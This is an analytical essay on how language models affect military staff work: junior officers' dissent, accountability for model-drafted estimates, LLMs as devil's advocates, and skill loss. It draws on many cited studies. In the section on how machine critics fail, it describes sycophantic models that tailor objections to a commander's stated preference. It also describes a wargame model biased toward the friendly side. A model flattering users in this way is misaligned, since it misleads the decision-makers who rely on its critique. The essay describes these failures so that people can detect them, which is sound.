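A patrol may find a problem with a plan the commander has already announced he prefers, such as mud on a road it uses. The finding helps only if somebody tells him, and the officer who has to do so is usually junior to him. Most experiments on AI advice leave this situation out because they test one person working alone at a screen.

### Where a model's authority comes from

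Formal authority is the right to give orders, which comes with rank and appointment. Staff officers who issue orders do so in the commander's name. Expert authority is the influence people have because others believe they know the subject. A captain of engineers can't give a general orders, but a sensible general listens to her advice about bridges. Armies generally expect staff officers who think a plan is wrong to say so before the commander decides, and to carry out the decision afterwards unless it is unlawful. This duty to dissent gives officers with expert authority a chance to influence those with formal authority.

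An LLM has no rank, and people seem less willing to obey software than a human boss. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* reports this result from several studies, but only for unethical instructions. A model's text can still gain formal authority when a senior officer endorses it or orders its use. Once a commander has praised a model's plan at the morning briefing, anyone who argues against the plan is also disagreeing with the commander. The effect is much the same when a chief of staff orders every section to start from the model's draft.

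Readers give a language model's text expert authority, sometimes without noticing. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), 93 percent of participants disagreed that an AI assistant was a leader of their team, and 77 percent disagreed that it was a member. Yet the assistant influenced what the teams paid attention to and which words they used. Asking officers whether a model has authority over them would therefore miss some of its influence.

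A model can write objections on request, but it cannot take on the duty to dissent. A major who objects in front of the commander may be risking a good evaluation, so his objection is some evidence of how strongly he holds his view. A model's objection doesn't provide this evidence, because the model risks nothing by making it.

### The major's fuel estimate

Suppose the division has 25 fuel tankers that carry 10,000 litres each, and the brigades on the far bank will need 400,000 litres by noon. The model's southern plan, which the commander already likes, has every tanker cross twice and would deliver 500,000 litres. The logistics officer, a major, thinks the only floating bridge will carry traffic in one direction until the afternoon, so no tanker can return for a second load. He expects 250,000 litres to arrive, 150,000 too few.

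The two figures differ because of one assumption. An engineer with a traffic timetable for the bridge could probably settle the matter in half an hour if someone asked him.

### When the commander asks the model himself

Normally, the major would work on the southern plan before the commander saw it. With a model on the classified network, the commander can ask for a plan himself at midnight, ask whether the division can supply it, and read that it can. By morning he has an opinion about a plan the major has not seen.

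Consulting the model directly has advantages too. Commanders have long sketched ideas before their staffs were ready, and one who tries out three ideas on a model may give the staff clearer guidance. He can also ask a passing question without a staff section working overnight to answer it. The risk is that he treats the model's answer as an independent check, because the model may repeat his own view, as GPT-4 tended to do with the doctors' diagnoses. No study appears to have followed a commander who works this way, so claims about the effect on his staff are untested.

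There is little other evidence about a leader's attitude to AI. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 British adults to imagine being a new consultant who sees how others in the firm get advice, then consults either an AI tool or a senior analyst. After learning that the client disliked the report, participants rated their regret from 1 to 5. Choosing the AI rather than the analyst raised regret by about 1.1 points when the analyst was the usual choice in the firm and by about 0.6 when the AI was. Whether the example came from the manager or from colleagues made no significant difference.

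This is weak evidence about commanders. The manager in the story had a habit but never expressed an opinion, and participants reported regret about a choice that the story made for them. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that a superior whose higher status was clearer might have had more influence, and a general's status is very clear. The obvious experiment would have a commander praise the model in front of some staffs, criticise it in front of others, and count the errors that each staff reports to him, but nobody seems to have run it.

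### Arguing against a superior and a machine

If the major raises his objection, he contradicts both the commander and the text that the commander likes, and he may be punished for it even if he is right. theHRDIRECTOR's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment in which people chose between an AI's recommendation and their own judgment, and managers then set their bonuses. The managers wanted them to follow the AI even when its advice was worse. TechRadar's article of the same title attributes the work to the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin. These are press accounts of an experiment with civilians, but a commander who evaluates his major has a similar power over him.

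In some headquarters, senior officers may look down on colleagues who depend on a language model. A major there might feel pressure to hide that he used one, and the commander would then not know which figures to question.

Agreement among several models could make the major's position harder still. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 348 crowdworkers received advice from AI panels of different sizes. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger ones brought no further gain. People relied too much on the AIs when they largely agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when a team's two AI advisers agreed, the team changed its answers more readily and was more accurate. Agreement between AIs can therefore be a useful signal, provided that they don't share mistakes. Given how alike the models' answers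 were in the missile study, three models that endorse the double fuel run may amount to one opinion. It is unknown whether one human dissenter has the same effect as one dissenting AI.

Research on the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something oneself, suggests that military hierarchy may add a further difficulty. Researchers can measure this feeling by asking people how responsible they feel, or by having them judge the time between an action and its result, which tends to seem shorter when they feel they caused the result. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even for good ends.

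But the major is doing what his job requires before there is an order to disobey, and the study does not show how cadets feel about that. Military training doesn't have a single effect either. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, only civilians and senior cadets felt less agency under orders than when choosing freely. The other groups showed no gap, which could mean that they felt responsible even under orders or that they felt little agency in either case.

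### Using the model to support dissent

The major could also use the model to challenge the plan by asking it to recalculate the fuel with a one-way bridge, which would probably give 250,000 litres. He should present the calculation, which anyone can check, rather than the model's endorsement, which is worth little because a model can produce arguments for either site.

He might instead want the model to raise the objection for him. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested something close to this with 96 Korean civilians, with an average age of 27. Participants were randomly assigned roles in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group spent 20 minutes in a text chat choosing a team leader or a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer the safe candidate and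 juniors the bold one. Juniors also knew the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a GPT-4o system posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the others, the junior could also send the system private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The table gives the juniors' averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

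| Juniors only | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe with it. Some had expected their opinion to carry more weight if the AI presented it, then saw the seniors dismiss it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors had a better experience when the AI made its own arguments, but that did not give them more power. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time.

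Only 12 juniors used the private channel, and the eight-message wait annoyed at least one of them, so a faster system might have done better. The choices had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether dissent improved decisions. These seniors discounted an AI that disagreed with them, while the commander at the river likes what his model wrote. People may well cite a model's output when it supports their view and dismiss it when it doesn't, but nobody has tested this in a headquarters.

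The major should probably raise the objection himself, because the commander can then ask him how he arrived at his figure. If the objection came from an unsigned machine message, the commander would have no one to ask.

### An estimate that nobody owns

In the case so far, the major made his own estimate. Suppose instead that a model drafted the logistics annex and the major skimmed it and sent it on. When the commander asks where the 500,000 litres come from, nobody knows. The major did not calculate the figure, the operations officer took it from the annex, and the commander assumed the staff had checked it.

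Calling the model a colleague may make this worse. In an experiment by Wiles, managers reviewed identical drafts labelled as the work of either an "AI employee" or an "AI tool". Among managers whose organisations already listed AI on the organisation chart, those who saw the "employee" label caught 16 percent fewer errors, made 44 percent more requests for further review and placed more of the accountability on the AI. The label had little effect on other managers. A result from one subgroup needs repeating, but it is relevant to Hegseth's wish that AI should be a "teammate", since a headquarters that puts an agent on its staff list might check work less carefully and request further review more often.

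Cadets have shown a similar shift in responsibility. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. However, the indirect measure of agency was higher in the difficult cases than in the easy ones, so the cadets were not simply detached. Deciding whether to fire is also very different from staff work such as writing a fuel estimate.

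An adviser can also change people's views while they believe they got there by their own reasoning. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. Most of the cadets who had changed their position on the robot's advice changed it again when they got the opposite recommendation, often returning to their original position. Those who changed their decisions cited their own reasoning rather than trust in the adviser. A commander influenced in this way could sincerely defend the southern plan as his own idea.

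Even without a machine, when one person gives an order and another carries it out, neither may feel responsible, because the first did not act and the second did not choose. *Only giving orders?* describes this possibility and cites earlier work by Pfister and colleagues, who used the time measure and found no sign of agency over the final outcome in leaders or followers. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that layers of machine output and confidence scores let leaders experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". The chapter gives no data for this claim, though Salatino's results with cadets offer some support. Legal responsibility is a separate question.

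A headquarters can deal with much of this by requiring every estimate to carry the name of an officer who can rebuild its main figures without the model. The major would then have had to explain the second trip before he sent the annex on.

### What each should be able to ask

The commander should be able to ask the major which figure his objection depends on, how he got it and what would make him withdraw it. A good answer would be that the tankers need two hours of return traffic before noon, and that he will drop the objection if the engineer can find those two hours. The commander should also ask whether the major made the estimate himself, since another model draft would not be an independent judgment.

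The major should be able to ask where the plan came from and whether anyone has checked that the tankers can return. He also needs to know whether the commander has decided or is only leaning, because his duty to dissent ends with the decision. If the commander hears the objection and accepts the shortage for the sake of surprise, the major has done his job. The commander has the authority to accept that risk, but rank should have no bearing on the number of tanker trips, which is a question of fact.

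Both should be able to ask whoever brought the model's text into the briefing what the files contain about the bridge. These rules seem sensible, but no one has tested whether staffs that follow them catch more errors. Published accounts of exercises with LLMs mostly cover errors and hours saved. Even the War College player's remark, "The machine said it was okay," is evidence only of deference to a machine. It doesn't show what happens when a junior officer challenges a superior who has adopted the machine's plan.

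### Smaller staffs

Proposals to shrink headquarters would leave fewer people there to object. In War on the Rocks, Richards and Arrington propose cutting mainly the staff who produce information. They argue that a small headquarters is easier to disperse and gives off fewer electronic signals, which matters when drones and long-range fire threaten command posts. They also point out that the staff must reconcile each new specialty with all the others. Going from twelve sections to eight reduces the number of pairs of sections from 66 to 28.

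The US Army plans to integrate AI into its command posts to speed up decisions, and it is eliminating 1,000 staff positions at its top headquarters. The Army's *Letter to the Force* announces both changes without presenting either as the reason for the other. According to the Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*, Hegseth wants AI-driven command and control in theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027.

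The main objection is that much of what looks like duplication is checking. The major finds the fuel problem because his section has to reconcile its estimate with the operations section's plan. Richards and Arrington accept part of this, warning that redundancy among people lets a headquarters survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief. But redundancy also catches mistakes on an ordinary day. Suppose three officers read the southern plan independently and each has a 40 percent chance of noticing the fuel problem. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent.

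An officer who notices an error helps the commander only by reporting it. Suppose three officers each have an independent 40 percent chance of noticing an error. If each one who notices it has only an even chance of mentioning it, the commander hears about it 49 percent of the time. With two officers who always speak up, the commander hears about it 64 percent of the time. A smaller staff can therefore catch more errors than a larger one if its members speak freely, which is the best reply to the objection that smaller staffs miss more errors. That reply fails if the officers all work from the same model's draft, because they will tend to miss the same things.

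In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue similarly that, across whole armed forces, shared models reduce the variety of thinking that lets people recognise surprise and deception. They want military academies to teach officers to make a habit of contesting plans. Canter also worries that uneven automation leaves interdependent teams working at very different speeds. A logistics section that still calculates by hand might raise its objection after the operations section has moved on.

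None of these writers has tested a smaller staff. The closest thing to a test is the staff college exercise in mission analysis, in which two students with agents did the work of fourteen. Weist and Kepley do not report how many objections the fourteen raised with one another.

A useful pilot would plant errors in the plans of a full staff and a reduced one, including errors that show up only when two sections compare their figures, and count how many reach the commander. If the same model writes the southern plan and the logistics estimate, both may well assume the second trip, with no major there to ask about the bridge.

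## Language models as critics of the staff's plan

If a smaller staff has nobody left to question details of a plan, such as a bridge, it could use a language model to do so. Using a model to criticise a plan is in some ways safer than using it to write one, because an officer can discard a bad objection in a minute, while a bad assumption in a plan goes forward until somebody notices it. But the criticism helps only if it finds a real fault and somebody acts on it.

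Headquarters had critics long before LLMs. A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against the favoured option. A red team is a group that attacks a plan from the adversary's or a critic's point of view. Authentic dissent is an objection from someone who believes it, like the major's doubt about the fuel.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers have studied two ways of building disagreement into a decision: devil's advocacy, in which someone attacks the proposal, and dialectical inquiry, in which someone also offers a counterproposal. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as showing that groups perform better with either technique than with expert advice and no conflict. A staff that briefs its commander on one recommended course of action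 and a throwaway alternative is close to the expert-advice condition.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) followed this up in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter led the group to more and better solutions than any of the three did. So a major whom the commander appoints as devil's advocate may lose some of his influence even if he believes his own objections.

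Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she complains that organisations want the stimulating effects of dissent "without the conflict or dislike" it causes. Using an LLM as a critic comes close to what she criticises.

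In the same interview she also says that one challenger frees other people to disagree with a unanimous majority, even when the challenger is wrong. If that holds for software, a mediocre objection from a model could still make it easier for a captain to speak up. Whether sincerity matters probably depends on the objection. If a critic says that the tankers can't return over the bridge, the engineer can check, so it makes no difference whether the critic believed it. But when someone says that the enemy commander is more cautious than the staff assumed, the staff has little to go on except that person's judgment and conviction.

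### Setting a model to attack a plan

To have a language model critique a plan, an officer should open a fresh session and paste in the plan and the intelligence, without saying who wrote the plan or which option the commander likes.

1. **Assumptions.** The officer asks what must be true for the plan to work and which document supports each item. For the southern plan, the list should include a firm farm road and tankers that can return over the bridge, with no document beside either. Officers should write their own list first. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance, but there the people did the looking.
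2. **The adversary's moves.** During COA analysis, the officer gives the model the enemy's forces, doctrine and position, and asks for the enemy's best reply to each move. For this job the model should get only what the enemy could see. If it has the whole plan, its replies will reflect the fact that the northern attack is a feint, which no real enemy would know.
3. **A pre-mortem.** The officer states that it is noon, the crossing has failed, and asks why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised this method for human teams, who find it easier to explain a failure than to predict one. It helps to ask for several unrelated causes and for the first sign of each that the staff would see.
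4. **The case for the rejected COA.** The officer asks for the best argument for the northern site, and for the smallest change in the staff's own scoring that would make it win.

The last request has an exact answer that the staff can check by hand. In the earlier scoring, the southern plan got 5 for surprise, 4 for speed and 2 for resupply, and the northern plan got 2, 3 and 5. If resupply has weight w and the other criteria have weight 1, the totals are 9 + 2w for the south and 5 + 5w for the north. The north wins once w is above 4/3. A commander who thinks resupply matters 1.5 times as much as surprise should cross in the north, and he may not have realised that such a small difference in weight would change the choice.

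An officer still has to go through the model's list of objections, assign each one worth checking to a named person, and write down why the others don't matter.

### Machine critics in group discussions

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-3.5, now long out of date, as a critic of group decisions. In 120 small groups, 350 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from a separate AI system, discussed the case by text and voted. Some groups had no critic. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued against either the group's majority or the AI system's prediction, and either posted three questions at the start or joined in throughout.

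Of the four critics, only the one that argued against the AI throughout the discussion raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because even if none of the four had any effect, there would be nearly a one in five chance that at least one would pass the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the critics significantly changed how often groups followed the AI's wrong predictions, the mistake a headquarters would most want a critic to prevent.

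The gain also came mainly on cases that resembled the AI's training data, where help was less needed. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained the AI on data that left out one kind of defendant, and it was right on only 37.5 percent of those cases, against 62.5 percent of the rest. The critic had the defendant's details and the AI's prediction, but no information about the gap in the training data. A critic of the southern plan would be in much the same position if nobody told it that no report covers the far bank.

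The groups with the most successful critic rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than groups without a critic did. An officer who asked those groups whether to keep the critic might have dropped it.

Two of the same researchers took part in a larger successor study, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem. Everyone saw four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The group could identify the best of three candidates only by pooling what its members knew. This is a fair model of a staff, where the logistics section knows about the tankers and the engineers know about the bridge.

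In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message when agreement came too fast. It sent the highest-scoring one if the score was above 70. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate (32.6 percent). When it wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5 percent), and the result was the same when it wrote to members privately.

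This is the best result so far for a machine in this role, though it doesn't show that the devil's advocate was responsible, because groups could get all three interventions. Part of the gain may also reflect more agreement rather than better judgment, because only unanimous votes counted as correct and the groups with the model had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. The members were strangers whose information initially pointed them to three different candidates, whereas members of a staff often lean towards the same plan, particularly if the commander has mentioned it. Still, a model that detects that the logistics officer has said nothing for ten minutes could bring out the fuel problem even if it has no information about bridges.

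The effect was much weaker when there was a hierarchy. In the Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues, the machine's counterarguments made the juniors more satisfied with the outcome but hardly changed the decisions.

### Counter-arguments for people who trust too much

A critic that intervenes only when people are too trusting might cause less irritation. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason had each participant answer 30 questions. For each one, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one experiment, with 30 people in each condition, the AI was an LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, answering school science questions.

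The system drew ten answers with reasons from the model and recommended the majority answer. When a participant's trust was above 8, it also showed one of the minority answers, with its reasons, as a counter-explanation. Among these participants, over-reliance (switching from one's own answer to the AI's when the AI was wrong) fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent. When trust was below 5, the system instead showed reasons for its recommended answer, and the rate at which participants rejected correct answers fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent.

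Participants still followed wrong advice four times in ten, and Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for this small comparison. Their tests with simulated assistants give stronger evidence. In those tests, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance among trusting participants by a relative 10 to 23 percent, including among doctors making diagnoses. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower.

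Showing the counter-explanation every time worked less well. With an overconfident assistant, trusting participants who always saw one performed worse than those who never saw one. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from slowing people down.

The method would be hard to use in a headquarters for two reasons. First, participants reported their trust after every question, just after learning whether the AI was right. A staff is not asked to rate its trust and does not get that immediate feedback. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of past answers, none of their five methods reliably detected high or low trust. Second, the method can produce a counter-explanation only if the model's answers to the same question sometimes differ. If the model answers all ten times that the farm road is firm,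 the officer sees no warning.

### The staff college wargame

The most detailed military trial comes from the Command and General Staff College. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal by Weist, Kepley and a second student, Major Braxton Musgrove, describes how they used an LLM to judge the results of each turn while a staff wargamed two COAs. They loaded a model comparable to GPT-4.1 with doctrine, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities. They instructed it to adjudicate impartially, so it acted more as a referee than as an opponent.

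For the first COA, the team described every friendly action in detail. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and officers often had to correct them. For the second, they ran two agents in parallel, one with the detailed description and one with only the main effort and key tasks. They found the results from the shorter description far more realistic. They think too much detail constrained the model's reasoning. It seems at least as likely that describing friendly actions in detail, with nothing comparable about the enemy, biased the results toward the friendly side. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the officers who wrote the prompts also judged what was realistic.

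In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix an enemy force of more than five, which means holding it in place. The model's result left the friendly force at 75 percent of its strength and the enemy at 40 percent. The staff thought this too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model cited air support, attack aviation and artillery, all of which the scenario made fully available. The staff had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have only a marginal effect. They reran the turn:

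| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Both marginal | Both marginal | 55% |

Weist and colleagues write that the test proved the model's logic sound. The test shows that the model's figures moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, but not that 75 percent is the right figure, which they had no independent way to check. More usefully, the disagreement exposed an assumption nobody had stated. An officer can now ask whether the artillery and the aircraft will be fully available, knowing that the battalion may lose another 20 points of its strength if neither is.

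The article recommends AI as a red team because it reasons "without friendly bias". The first course of action is evidence against that, since the model favoured the friendly side until the team changed the prompt. In the third turn, too, the model was more optimistic than the staff.

### Why nobody mentioned Taiwan

The Army strategists' exercise of 1 July 2025 suggests a different weakness. Neither the students nor Donovan raised Taiwan when planning a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Wilcox and Metcalf point out that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. They conclude that a language model cannot arrive at a consideration that nobody has supplied, no matter how it is prompted.

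The exercise doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, whose training text must have contained a great deal about China and Taiwan, so the connection was hardly unprecedented. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that anyone asked Donovan what the proposal had left out. The exercise shows that a model asked to help with a proposal may not point out what is missing without being asked. A student who had asked which regional disputes the response could affect would very probably have seen Taiwan in the list, but that student would already have suspected that the proposal was too narrow.

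This is a reason to make the pre-mortem and the list of assumptions routine, so that somebody asks what is missing even when nobody suspects an omission. Doing so is compatible with Wilcox and Metcalf's advice that planners think about a problem before consulting the model, and then use its output to look for their own blind spots.

### How a machine critic fails

A sycophantic model may agree with the user instead of criticising the plan. An officer can test for this by asking for a critique of the same plan twice, saying once that the commander favours the southern option and once that he favours the northern one. If the objections change to match the stated preference, they are of little use for judging the plan.

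A model told to object will object even to a perfect plan, just as ChatGPT wrote persuasive reasons for any answer Kim and colleagues chose. Eight objections from the model are therefore no evidence that the plan has problems. Many of its objections will also be true but useless. One participant in the experiment by Lee and colleagues complained of "arbitrary questions that didn't seem connected to our discussion".

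People learn to stop reading a critic that raises false alarms. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the critic sometimes repeated itself or asked for information that the groups didn't have. Some groups ignored it, and others made fun of it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions, while too much overloads the group and makes it less willing to use the critic at all. The paper doesn't measure these effects.

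Ignoring a model's objections can be a mistake even when most of them are wrong. Suppose that checking an objection takes ten minutes and missing an error loses the staff ten hours. Checking then saves time on average if more than one objection in sixty is right. A model that is right one time in twenty is well above that threshold, but there is a better than even chance that its first dozen objections are all wrong, and few officers would read the thirteenth. Some false alarms waste more than ten minutes. If the model invents a minefield on the southern bank, the staff may send a patrol there that should have gone to check the road.

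The hardest problem arises when the same model writes the plan and the critique. Suppose the southern plan has five errors, of which two are slips, such as a wrong unit name, and three come from gaps in the division's files. The model may well catch the slips on a second reading, but it will probably miss the other three because it still has the same files, and the staff will have a plan that appears to have withstood criticism. Changing to another company's model helps only so far, since seven of the eight models in the missile study chose the same strategy every time. It would probably help more to give the critic different information, such as the engineer's traffic timetable, the patrol reports and a list of what no report covers.

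### Two objections at the river

Suppose an officer asks for objections to the southern plan and gets this:

> The plan may underestimate enemy resistance on the far bank. Weather could delay the bridge. The staff should ensure robust logistics and keep a flexible reserve.

A language model asked to criticize a river-crossing plan may raise only objections that are true of every river crossing. No officer could check them, and no finding would resolve them. The staff will agree, add a line about flexibility to the risk paragraph and feel that somebody has reviewed the plan.

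A useful objection would look more like this:

> The plan delivers 500,000 litres of fuel by noon only if every tanker crosses twice. Nothing in the files shows when tankers can return over the bridge. If none can, only 250,000 litres will arrive, and the brigades need 400,000.

This version identifies the assumption, states that the files don't support it, and gives the size of the shortage if the assumption is wrong. The criticism could still be mistaken, because the engineer may have a gap in the traffic for returning tankers. He can check in half an hour, and it doesn't matter to him that a machine raised the question.

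## The planning skills of staff officers

The engineer can check the model's objection in half an hour because he has worked out bridge traffic many times. An officer who joined the section last year and has always had a model to draft his estimates might take much longer, or might not know what to ask the bridge crew. People call this deskilling, but the word covers three different effects.

Relying on a language model for planning can affect an officer's skills in three ways. The first is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A major who used to estimate march times well stops doing it and gets worse, though some practice may restore his skill. The second is that an officer never acquires the ability, because a model has done the estimates since he was a lieutenant. He needs teaching that he never had. The third is replacement, which may do no harm. An officer gets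 slower at laying out an order and better at instructing a model and finding its mistakes. If he no longer needs the old skill and does need the new one, he probably requires no remedy.

### What officers learn by planning

Four staff skills are most exposed: estimating time and supply, reading terrain, writing orders, and judging whether a plan is feasible.

Estimating is mostly arithmetic, but an officer has to know which numbers to ask for. Suppose the southern plan has the bridge in by 0400 and 200 tanks over it by dawn, at 0600. Tanks cross a floating bridge slowly and keep well apart. At 8 kilometres an hour, with one tank every 100 metres, 80 tanks cross in an hour, so the last gets over at about 0630, in daylight. An officer who has never estimated a crossing may not know that spacing limits the rate, and so may see nothing wrong with "by dawn".

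Reading terrain may be the safest of the four skills for now, because models handle maps badly. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* describes an attempt to use Palantir's platform to develop courses of action for a battalion, in which the most notable weakness was the lack of robust graphics. Writing an order is partly layout, which a model does well, and partly deciding what each brigade must do. Judging feasibility depends on the other three skills.

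Staff officers build planning skills by trying, making mistakes and finding out why. A captain whose column arrives two hours late after he wrote the march table will remember what he left out. If a model wrote the table, he made no attempt of his own and learns from the late column only that the model was wrong. How much this loss of practice matters depends on what he hands over, as *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues. It uses the term "answer offloading" for handing over the thinking that a task is meant to teach, as opposed to chores.

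An officer who can't plan can still catch some errors in a plan. Anyone can compare unit names with a list, and a general who hasn't written a fuel estimate for ten years can still ask where the figure of 500,000 litres comes from. But to notice that a plan has no traffic timetable, an officer must know that it needs one, and somebody on the staff must be able to work out the answer to the general's question.

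### Experienced people who start using AI

The most direct evidence of skill decay comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the colon with a camera. In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect suspicious growths during the examination. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

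Neither the doctors nor the patients were randomly assigned, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

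| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, but using it on other patients | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when Budzyń measured them, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Their result also doesn't rule out a real loss, because at the lower end of the trial's margin of error, their detection rate would have dropped from 28 to about 23 percent.

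An endoscopist watches the screen throughout an examination, with or without the software, and sees many patients, so he can recover a lost habit within weeks. A staff officer might plan a river crossing only once in several years, and if he asks a language model for a draft plan, he may not study the far bank until the draft exists. A loss of skill that soon passes in a clinic could matter a great deal to a headquarters that loses access to its model and has to plan that night.

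Pilots are in some ways a closer comparison, because they too must take over when automation fails. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and three colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding which navigational step came next. If staff work is similar, an officer who has relied on a model will soon remember how to lay out an order but will be slower to see that its timings can't work. The sample was small, though, and the study compared levels of automation within one session instead of following pilots for years.

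### People who learn with AI

Evidence on failing to learn a skill in the first place is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which helped run the trial. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

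The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to programmers without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. The finding is closely relevant to staffs because, when a model writes a draft, the officers' remaining job is to find its faults.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of its users into six patterns. By their figures, the 12 who left the coding or the repairs to the assistant averaged about 33 percent on the quiz, while the 12 who asked it to explain things averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people with no AI. But the programmers chose their own way of working, and those who asked for explanations may already have been better students. The quiz also came right after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone knew a month later.

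In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had online participants solve fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and had everyone solve three more problems alone. In the first experiment, participants who had used GPT-5 solved 57 percent of the last three problems, and the others solved 74 percent. However, the researchers had excluded weak participants in a way that removed more of them from the group without AI. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this, and the gap shrank. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 71 percent, and the others solved 77 percent. People who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints scored 76 percent.

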